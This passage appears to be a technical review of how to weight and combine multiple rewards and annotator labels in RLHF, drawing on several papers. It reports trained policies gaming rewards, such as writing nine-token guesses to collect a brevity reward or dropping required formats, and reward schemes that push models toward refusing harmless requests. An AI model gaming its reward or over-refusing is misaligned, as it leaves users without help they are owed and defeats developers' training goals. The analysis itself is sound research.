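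Using whitening to adjust for correlation between two rewards can make the smaller weight negative. For positive weights a and b, this happens when the correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). Olaleye and colleagues trained a model on maths problems with a weight of 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for the right format, which puts the threshold at 0.55. An answer got the format reward only if it was also correct, so early in training the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, and whitening changed the weights to 2.94 and −2.01. During training, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising, because the model got the most reward for correct answers in the wrong format. With two overlapping privacy rules of unequal importance, the same adjustment could reward a model for breaking the less important one.

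Merging near-duplicate rules is safer, and Olaleye and colleagues recommend it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out criteria during training so that the policy can't exploit them, and it treats criteria with similar wording as a single block. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being left out, three copies of one requirement are all left out only 12.5% of the time, while a block containing all three is left out 50% of the time.

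Overlap also arises when a developer adds a general preference score to a set of rules, as DeepMind did. The preference score already reflects some of what the rules measure, so those qualities count twice. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) removes the part of the preference score that the rules can predict and adds only the rest.

### The case for equal weights

Estimated weights contain errors, which can reduce accuracy by more than the better weighting improves it. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared fitted weights with equal ones in several prediction problems. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The fitted weights come from regression and were tested on people whose data was not used to fit them.

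| Prediction | Data | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights did better than equal weights only where there was plenty of data. Dawes's rule of thumb is that they need at least 15 to 20 observations per predictor. Equal weights do well because the accuracy of a weighted sum has a "flat maximum", which means that weights near the best ones work almost as well. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8.

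By that rule, ten safety rules would need 150 to 200 labelled pairs. ENCORE had about 70,000, so a shortage of data would not have been a good reason to avoid fitting weights. But even a large dataset can lead to poor weights if its labels measure the wrong thing, as when many annotators chose the more helpful response instead of the safer one. Equal weights avoid learning from such labels. They also make sense when a developer has only a few hundred expert labels, or writes new rules for each prompt and has no labels.

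Fan and colleagues' results also support this. They compared equal weights with the official weights, which count a hard requirement three times as much as a soft one. Although the official weights also determined the correct ranking, using them in the reward did not reliably beat equal weights. With Mistral-7B, applying learned weights to the raw scores raised the Exact score by only 0.4 points, while clipping with equal weights raised it by 4.4.

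Dawes's argument requires the scores to be on a common scale, because equal weights on unstandardised variables "would be nonsensical". Each score must also point in the right direction. Even then, the choice of weights makes little difference only if the scores don't conflict. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y falls to 0.5, and at −0.8 it is zero. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict in this way, since a refusal may score well on harmlessness and badly on helpfulness. Equal weighting is therefore easier to defend among several safety rules than between safety and helpfulness.

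Equal weights can also hide double counting. Dawes describes how Denver's police chose a new bullet in the 1970s. Policymakers had three concerns: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury, and avoiding harm to bystanders. They couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers advising them used equal ones. But the experts' ratings for injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so that shared factor had about twice the weight of stopping an attacker. The equal weights didn't make the result neutral, though the city accepted it and perhaps people wanted that balance.

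A developer can also use weights between fully fitted and equal ones. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, a blog post named after Dawes's paper, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggests writing each weight as a common value times a factor that is probably close to 1. Giving the factors a standard deviation of 0.2, for instance, assumes that most lie between 0.6 and 1.4, and a fitted factor would fall outside that range only if the data strongly supported it. Gelman had not tried the idea. For safety rules, it would let a clearly uninformative rule lose weight while preventing a small sample from giving a useful rule a negative weight.

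## What if annotators disagree because their values differ?

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each pair has one true label, so it can make a careful annotator with minority values look unreliable. Suppose five annotators compare answers to questions about drugs. On half of the pairs, one answer is clearly better and all five pick it. On the other half, four annotators pick the franker answer and the fifth picks the more cautious one. The model estimates that the four are right 100% of the time and the fifth 50%. Even if the fifth annotator read every answer carefully, their log-odds weight is zero, the same as for someone who tosses a coin. If they disagreed with the other four on 60% of the pairs, their weight would be −0.41, and each of their labels would count as evidence for the opposite answer.

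Weighting rules by annotator agreement can weaken the protection a rule is meant to give. If one group recognises demeaning stereotypes that other annotators miss, the labels for the rule against stereotypes will conflict. A developer who takes the conflict as a sign of unreliability will lower the rule's weight, leaving the people it protects more exposed to those stereotypes.

Some disagreement is error, and keeping it in the data doesn't help anyone, including minorities. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the US to rate the safety of chatbot conversations, then discarded the ratings of 19 for poor work. Some of the 19 had rushed, and others had given every conversation the same label. Unclear instructions also cause disagreement, as NVIDIA found with HelpSteer2. So it matters how much disagreement comes from each cause.

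### What do annotators disagree about?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the two datasets that RGPO later used. Not counting pairs with only ties and slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes of disagreement. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

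| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not annotator error. The table supports a weaker claim, because nobody asked the annotators for their reasons and none of the categories covers carelessness. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so the researchers could easily mistake a random click for a disagreement about length. The samples were also small, with 100 pairs per dataset to develop the categories and 50 more to check that the researchers applied them consistently.

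Most of these disagreements are also about the meaning of the prompt or about taste, such as a preference for bullet points, which few people would call a value. Questions of safety and refusal are common in MultiPref and almost absent from HelpSteer2, so the mix of disagreements depends heavily on the prompts. A developer can't assume that either column describes disagreement about safety rules.

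DICES is closer to that case. Its main part has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Every rater answered 16 questions about every conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and other policies, and a single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" rating. After the 19 raters were removed, each conversation had 104 ratings. About 60% of all ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

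Safety experts disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Weighting raters by their agreement with other raters would therefore favour lenient people, while weighting them by their agreement with the experts would favour strict ones.

Agreement also varied between groups. White raters agreed with one another most on two measures, including the share who chose the most popular answer, but Latine raters agreed most on a third, inter-rater reliability. Weighting raters by agreement within their own group would therefore favour different groups depending on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere beliefs from error needs more work.

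Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to separate them by working out the rules each DICES rater seemed to follow. A language model first marked which concepts appeared in each conversation, such as "the model changes the subject". For each rater, an algorithm then found short combinations of concepts that predicted an "unsafe" label. The researchers compared these combinations with those from the experts' labels. In a test on five judge models, the method predicted 71% to 83% of the labels. It also detected the difference when the team told one judge to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe.

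The comparison turned up three kinds of disagreement:

- Some raters had misread the task. They marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the question was about the chatbot's reply.
- Some had read an unclear policy differently from the experts. They thought it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject without objecting, or to ask a follow-up question about a harmful topic.
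- Some groups had different priorities. When a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot answered kindly and moved on to Mount Everest, Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe and older raters tended to accept it.

The developer should explain the task again if annotators misunderstood it, rewrite the policy if it is unclear, and decide whose view should count if annotators' values differ. A lower weight is at best a stopgap for misunderstandings.

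Oesterling and colleagues don't say how common each kind is. They point out that their models show what people disagree about but not why, so a rater who objects to changing the subject may have read the policy differently or hold a stricter view. They say they used all 123 raters, so some of the confusion may come from the 19 whom the DICES team had removed.

For most demographic groups, the models found conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding these groups' rules to the majority's. But these rules can only make a response look less safe, so the combined model would flag any response that even one group objects to. With enough groups, a policy trained this way could refuse many harmless requests. Adding rules also wouldn't help a minority that wants franker answers.

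### Asking the same person twice

Someone who gives opposite answers to the same question on different days probably isn't expressing a settled value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that developers test whether each person is consistent before interpreting disagreement between people. Each person must label the same question at least twice, just as *RAR²* needs repeated verdicts from a judge.

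Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people in PRISM who had rated the same exchange more than once on its 100-point scale. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. Of these 44 inconsistent cases, they attributed 25 to having no real opinion, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to mistakes and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

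In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. In 17% of cases where the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Giving inconsistent people less weight looks much safer than giving dissenters less weight, because someone with a stable minority view keeps full weight. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the weights are unlikely to single out any such group. But the weights would still change the outcome. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

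Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. But strict raters may look consistent only because their ratings are near the top of the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything above 90 can't contradict themselves by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Comparing raters with similar average ratings would help to settle this, and a developer should do so before letting the filter make the policy stricter.

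Consistency tests also miss differences in interpretation. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will pass. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other statistical checks and interviews to find such cases. They leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces better reward models.

### What are the annotators for?

Whether a dissenting label is a mistake depends on what the developer wanted from the annotator. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. In "extension", annotators apply the developer's views to cases it has no time to judge. In "evidence", they help the developer learn facts about the world or about what a community thinks. In "authority", they have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the public.

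Coyne argues that checking whether annotators agree makes sense when the labels are meant to capture the developer's own views or facts about the world. It makes little sense for the other purposes, where the developer may need to know about the disagreement. The table extends this argument to weights.

| What the annotator does | What a dissenting label means | A sensible basis for the weight |
|---|---|---|
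| Applies the developer's policy | Probably a mistake about the policy | Agreement with the developer's own labels |
| Reports a fact, such as a safe dose | Probably a mistake, unless the dissenter knows more | Accuracy or expertise |
| Shows what a community thinks | Part of the answer | The share of the community the person represents |
| Decides on the public's behalf | A vote | A fair voting procedure |

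OpenAI's early InstructGPT project fits the first row. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject job candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That may be an objectionable way to choose a chatbot's values, but measuring reliability by agreement with the researchers suits the goal of matching their preferences.

One response can involve several roles. In the measles example, a doctor's label should outweigh a layperson's on whether the health advice is correct, but not on whether the message is insulting. Coyne recommends collecting labels separately for each kind of question, which fits well with having one reward head per rule.

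The wording of the question can also change which weights make sense. Any sincere answer to "Do you find this offensive?" is correct, but a developer could check answers to "Would most people find this offensive?" against a survey, and could reasonably give more weight to annotators who predict its results well.

The authority role is the hardest for annotators to fill. Coyne argues that they have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer agrees to be bound by their judgments. Most annotator pools don't meet these conditions, and giving every crowdworker an equal vote wouldn't make a pool representative. Coyne also warns that a company could hide its own responsibility by presenting its chatbot's behaviour as the public's choice while overruling annotators it disagreed with.

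The distinctions don't settle every case, because people disagree about whether harmfulness is a fact, a social convention or a political question. A developer has to take a position on that before choosing a row of the table. Separate labels also don't determine how much each rule should count in the total reward.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

A developer who wants every annotator's preference to count still has to decide whether strong preferences should count for more. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, but a minority badly need the information.

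Suppose 60% of users mildly prefer answer A, which leaves the grant out, and 40% strongly prefer answer B, which includes it. The majority values A at 1 and B at 0, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 5. The average value is 0.6 for A and 2.0 for B, so B is better overall if the two groups' numbers are comparable.

The labels don't show how strongly annotators prefer an answer. If 60% of them prefer answer A to answer B and everyone picks the answer they prefer, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than B's. With a starting model that is equally likely to write either answer and a drift penalty of λ = 0.1, the ideal policy writes A 98% of the time. The labels would be the same whether the minority preferred B strongly or mildly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, however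 many there are.

Random errors in people's choices can reveal some of the missing information. If each group's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the majority picks A only 73% of the time and the minority picks B 99% of the time, so B wins 56% of the comparisons. If asked the same question twice, 99% of the minority would repeat their answer, but only 61% of the majority would. Weighting annotators by consistency would therefore widen B's lead. In this example, consistency measures how much people care as well as how careful they are.

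The result also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the learned reward ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each response by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose the developer adds a poor answer, C, which the majority ranks last and the minority ranks between B and A. If everyone again picks the response they prefer, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The reward now ranks B first, even though 60% of annotators still prefer A to B.

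Annotators who understood this could exploit it. If the majority pretended to prefer C to B, A would come first again. Weighting annotators by how much they agree with others would instead encourage them to guess what most people will say.

### Keeping the disagreement in the reward

Ordinary reward models tend to score one response well above the other even when annotators disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict helpfulness on HelpSteer2's five-point scale, using the annotators' combined labels. When annotators agreed on a winner, the two responses' predicted scores differed by an average of 1.57 points. When some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the average difference was still 1.34 points.

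Replacing annotators with a judge doesn't solve this. On MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed over whether the chatbot should comply or refuse, a judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without identifying which labels were which. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

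| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, ranked by average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking responses by their worst plausible score. When the same model ranked them by their average score, it did worse than the ordinary model. Ranking by the worst score suits jailbreaks, where an answer can score very low under one set of labels and high under the other.

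Distributional models can also flag pairs that people are likely to disagree about, though not very well. Given one contested pair and one agreed pair from HelpSteer2, the best model that Zhang and colleagues trained identified the contested one 65% of the time. Ordinary reward models scored about 49%, no better than chance. An accuracy of 65% may be good enough to choose pairs for extra labels, but not to decide how a policy should treat each one.

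Another approach is to fit a separate reward model to each group of annotators. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) groups annotators by their labels and trains the policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. *MPO* (2025) describes this max–min objective as a generalisation of the weighted sum. In effect, the weights keep shifting to the group that the policy currently serves worst.

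In their experiments, a single reward model predicted a minority's preferences less accurately than chance. GPT-4 simulated two groups. When the groups were equal in size, the model correctly predicted the preferences of one group 67% of the time and the other 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger than the second, the figures were 72% and 42%.

Policies trained with the max–min objective beat their starting model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A policy trained on a single reward from the ten-to-one data scored 55% and 45%. A policy trained on a single reward from equal groups scored 56% and 52%, and this is the fairer comparison because the max–min method seems to have had equal groups too. Max–min was also ahead for both groups in the other two datasets, but each test used only 50 prompts, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

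The max–min objective works best when one response can please everybody. In an earlier experiment, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and the policy learned to write short, positive reviews. In the Pell Grant example, the groups want opposite things, and the result depends on where each group's zero point is set. That choice is arbitrary because a reward model fitted to comparisons has no fixed zero point, but it matters because max–min compares one group's reward level with another's. The table shows the results when each group's less-liked answer scores 0 and when its favourite scores 0, ignoring the drift penalty.

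| Method | Less-liked answer scores 0 | Favourite answer scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | B | B |
| Highest average minus one standard deviation | A | B |
| Max–min | A 83% of the time | A 17% of the time |

In the first column, a policy that writes A with probability p gives the majority p on average and the minority 5(1 − p), which are equal when p is 5/6. In the second column, the majority loses 1 − p on average and the minority loses 5p, which are equal when p is 1/6. The groups' gains are therefore equalised under the first zero point and their losses under the second. The middle row shows that penalising disagreement, as a cautious distributional model does, can also favour either side depending on the zero point.

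Max–min also makes careless annotators more harmful. If the sorting step puts them in a separate group, that group's fitted reward will stay nearly flat whatever the policy does. The group may then always look worst off, and training will optimize a reward fitted to noise. Developers who use separate group rewards therefore need consistency tests more than those who average all annotators together.

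### Preferences that no single reward can fit

Sometimes a group's combined preferences have no consistent order. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. To reproduce these shares, a Bradley–Terry reward would have to put A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by ln 2. No reward can do this, because the three differences must add up to zero and these add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, as it would if no annotator had a preference.

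*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how this problem depends on the list of numbers that a reward model uses to represent a response. It splits the model's avoidable error into two parts. The first arises when the list is too crude to tell different responses apart, and the second when the model can tell them apart but no single reward fits the preferences between them. A more detailed list reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it exposes more cycles in those preferences. In tests on simulated preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail.

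This doesn't mean developers should make their reward models cruder. If a more detailed list contains everything in the cruder one, the best achievable fit can't get worse, because the model can ignore the extra detail. When the total error rose in the tests, it was probably because of how the rewards were fitted. The limit comes from the cycle itself, which a better language model can't remove.

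Separate reward heads for each group can represent a cycle accurately, since each group's own ranking is consistent. But adding the heads together produces a single reward again. With equal weights and evenly spaced scores, A, B and C tie. Unequal weights usually break the tie, and the winner then depends on which group the developer chose to weight more heavily.

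## What do the weights do to the trained model?

Most tests of weighting schemes use the combined reward to rank existing responses. During training, a policy writes its own responses and moves towards whatever gets the most reward. If the weights give too high a reward to one kind of response in a thousand, the error will barely change the result of a ranking test. But once a policy happens to write that kind of response, training can make it the usual one.

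### From weights to probabilities

With a weighted sum and a drift penalty λ, the ideal policy described earlier is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(Σ w_k r_k(x, y) / λ).

To see why, let Z be the number that the right-hand side must be divided by to make the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the training objective turns it into

λ ln Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on the policy π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

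Only the ratios w_k/λ matter, so lowering the weights of unreliable rules without changing the others also keeps the policy closer to its starting model. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 strengthens every other rule instead. The two methods have the same effect under GRPO, which cancels any factor common to all the weights.

Small changes in a weight can have large effects because the weight is in an exponent. Suppose one response scores 0.5 higher than another on some rule, and λ is 0.1. The rule multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by 2.7 if the rule's weight is 0.2, 7.4 if it is 0.4, and 20 if it is 0.6.

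### What a weighted sum can't choose

Suppose a policy can write three responses to a prompt, with helpfulness and safety scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With weights w and 1 − w, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced response never ranks first, whatever the weights.

Average scores can hide this problem. If a policy writes the first response half the time and the second response the other half, it averages 0.5 on both rules. That is higher than the balanced response's score on each, even though every user gets either a dangerous answer or a useless one.

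Setting a limit on average harm doesn't solve it either. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, cite as earlier work, treats safety as a cost with a constraint. Training maximises

helpfulness − ν · cost

and raises ν while the average cost is above the limit. The developer chooses the limit, and training finds the weight. Suppose the developer requires an average safety score of at least 0.4. Writing the first response 60% of the time and the second 40% meets the limit with an average helpfulness of 0.6, while the balanced response manages only 0.4. To favour the balanced response, the reward has to penalise imbalance within each response.

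Multiplying the scores penalizes a response that does badly on one of them. Responses scoring (0.95, 0.15) and (0.55, 0.55) on helpfulness and safety both average 0.55 under equal weights, but their products are 0.14 and 0.30. Ordinary weights don't change how a product ranks responses, since doubling one score doubles every product. A developer who wants a rule to count less has to use an exponent below 1. For example, raising the safety score to the power 1/2 turns 0.15 into 0.39. A score of zero stays at zero under any positive exponent, so a high helpfulness score can't make up for it. The drawback is that a good response gets no reward if one of its scores is mistakenly zero.

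Combining policies after training is another option, but it doesn't escape the limits of a sum. Ramé and colleagues proposed one version in 2023, known as rewarded soups, which Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, describe as interpolating between policies trained on separate rewards. The developer can then change the mix without training again. If π_k is the ideal policy for rule k alone and the weights add up to 1, the ideal policy for the weighted sum is proportional to

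Π π_k^(w_k).

Multiplying the separate policies' probabilities in this way would give exactly the same policy as the weighted sum. Averaging their parameters takes less compute but at best approximates that policy.

### Rewards that act like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the policy they want and work back to the reward. They call a response good on a rule if people would prefer it to a reference response. For harmlessness, the reference might be "I can't answer that". The policy they want writes each response with a probability proportional to

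π_ref(y | x) · P(good on every rule)^(1/λ).

Comparing this with the formula for π* shows that the reward must be the logarithm of that probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a response is good on rule k is σ(r_k − ref_k), where ref_k is the reference response's reward. If judgments under different rules are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add:

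r = Σ ln σ(r_k − ref_k)

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two rules, and another has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. A plain sum of the raw rewards scores the two responses equally. But the first response has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both rules, while the second has a 45% chance. With λ = 1, the transformed reward therefore multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by 1.8.

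The effective weights now depend on the response, because the slope of ln σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), the chance that the response falls short of the reference. For the second response, a small improvement on the first rule counts 55 times as much as the same improvement on the second rule.

The team tested this by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a separate reward model for each objective. For the baseline, they tried nine weightings of the raw sum and kept the best. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both objectives. The transformed reward did better than the best raw sum at every strength of the drift penalty. It also did better when used only to pick the best of up to 191 sampled responses, a test in which the policy could not learn to exploit the reward.

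Policies trained on the raw sum got worse results when they could move far from the starting model, which is a typical sign of reward exploitation. In separate tests with one objective at a time, policies trained on raw rewards more often formatted answers as lists or told users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. The transformed reward made both behaviors less common.

The measure of success favors policies that are good on both objectives at once, which is also what the transformed reward aims for. A developer who would accept a slightly less safe answer for a much more helpful one might score the policies differently. The developer also still sets weights indirectly by choosing the reference responses. With a lower reference for harmlessness, the policy stops gaining from harmlessness sooner and concentrates on helpfulness. Like a plain sum, the formula counts near-duplicate rules several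 times, so a response with an 80% chance of passing each of nine toxicity rules gets a factor of 0.8⁹, or about 0.13.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a product to train GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues describe the reward as

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Severe or definite violations of the content policy get s = 0, and minor borderline ones get something in between. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

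The invented scores below are for a request that could serve a legitimate purpose or a dangerous one.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Instructions with some details removed | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the gap between a curt refusal and a helpful one is 0.25 with the average and 0.50 with the product. So under the drift-penalty formula, the product pushes the policy away from curt refusals twice as hard as the average does.

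OpenAI compared this approach, called safe-completion training, with its earlier training, which rewarded the model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. Both models had a setup similar to o4-mini's. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old one's, and found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%. The share of clearly unsafe answers fell by a third. Automatic grading, however, showed a small decline in safety on malicious prompts about illicit activity, although OpenAI says the extra failures were probably less serious.

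The comparison can't show how much multiplying h and s contributed, because the two models also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning. The new method's examples teach a third option between complying and refusing. To isolate the effect of multiplying, OpenAI would need to train a third model on the new examples, with an average of h and s as the reward.

### Rules that depend on other rules

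A product treats every rule as essential. Often the relation is looser, and one rule only makes sense if another holds. Credit for explaining health advice clearly, for instance, should shrink if the advice is wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, build these relations into a method called GEAR. A language model draws a graph of which rules depend on which, and GEAR then discounts the dependent rules' scores. For a rule i that depends on one other rule j, the adjusted score is

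q_i = p_i · (q_j + (1 − q_j) f)

where p_i is the judge's score and f is the share of credit that survives if rule j fails. The defaults for f are 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if rule i doesn't apply at all unless j holds. GEAR then adds up the adjusted scores with the usual weights.

In the measles example, answer B recommends vitamins and scores 0.3 for correct health advice. If it scored 0.9 on a new rule about explaining the advice clearly, and correctness were a strong prerequisite, the adjusted score would be 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 0.40.

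Setting f = 0 could also help with rules that are usually irrelevant. For example, if the rule "condemns violence" depended on another rule that checks whether the response discusses violence, it would stop adding random scores to cake recipes.

The table shows the average score on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. All the policies were trained on the same rules with GRPO, and each score is the average of three runs.

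| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate: no credit unless the prerequisite holds | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Conditions written into the rules, then a plain sum | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Writing the conditions into the text of the rules produced about half of the gain, so a developer could start there. The graph also matters, because a graph with randomly rewired links did slightly worse than a plain sum on the medical benchmark.

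GEAR may also help simply because it moves a lot of weight from dependent rules to basic ones. By the team's automatic measure, dependent rules kept only 27% of their scores even when their prerequisites held, though they kept 65% in cases that people had labelled. Comparing GEAR with a plain sum that has the same shift in weights would show whether GEAR's logic adds anything. The main results don't cover refusals, so it's unclear how GEAR would affect a chatbot's caution.

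### Policies that chase the easy reward

Li and colleagues, from the University of British Columbia and Amazon, tested what happens when one reward is much easier to earn than another. They trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in at least one of four attempts, and its average response length.

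| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B solved | Tokens | Qwen3-4B solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 328 | 63.4 | 310 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 | 9 | 22.0 | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 40 | 21.3 | 9 |
| Lower of the two scores | 14.2 | 9 | 21.9 | 9 |
| Adjustable constraint | 14.0 | 9 | 22.2 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 45.3 | 220 | 58.1 | 175 |

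With equal weights, both models learned to write a bare nine-token guess. Lowering the brevity weight to 0.1 barely helped. A guess always gets a reward of 0.1, while a serious attempt gets, on average, 0.9 times its chance of success, so guessing gets more reward on any problem the model solves less than one time in nine.

GRPO makes this worse. If none of eight responses is correct and only one is short, the short one's advantage is about 2.5 whether brevity has a weight of 0.1 or 0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. MO-GRPO, Ichihara and colleagues' method that normalises each reward separately, collapsed in the same way.

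Taking the lower of the two scores also failed, even though it rewards only answers that are both correct and short. A long correct solution earns nothing under this rule, so the models earned the most reward by guessing and occasionally being right. The reward in the last row avoids this by giving 0.5 for a correct long answer, 1 for a correct short one, and nothing for a wrong answer of any length.

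A weight that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. When the second reward was for answering with a negative number, a weight of 0.1 hardly affected the larger model, which still solved 61.6% of the problems. At the same weight, the smaller model solved 4.0% and gave negative answers almost every time.

These second rewards are artificial, but safety scores can have the same weakness. A refusal satisfies most safety rules on any prompt, while a helpful answer to a difficult question takes skill. If every response in a group is unhelpful, the refusals get all of the positive advantage, however small the safety weight is.

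A gate like the one in the last row needs an accurate rule to control it. In that row, an exact check of the answer controlled the gate, and the gate worked. GEAR's hard gate relied on a judge's verdicts and did worse than no gate. Reliability may therefore matter more for choosing which rule controls the others than for setting the weights.

The team chooses the controlling rule automatically, by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the policy least. This could go wrong for safety, because training on a safety score alone would probably make the model refuse everything. That is a big change, so helpfulness might be chosen as the controlling rule instead. A developer should choose the controlling rule directly.

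### Weights in safety training

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains models that use software tools, such as tools for searching the web or deleting files. Its reward combines four scores, with different weights for harmful, sensitive and harmless tasks.

| Task | Tool choice | Tool inputs | Final response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
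| Harmless | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Three models trained with these fixed weights scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety than the same models trained with weights that a language model wrote for each task. On ordinary tool use, they scored between 1.0 points lower and 0.8 points higher. Weights tailored to each task therefore brought no clear benefit. The comparison provides little evidence about weighting by reliability, since programs check every criterion except one and there is hardly any judge noise to correct. The fixed weights also had a small advantage because the team used this comparison to choose them.

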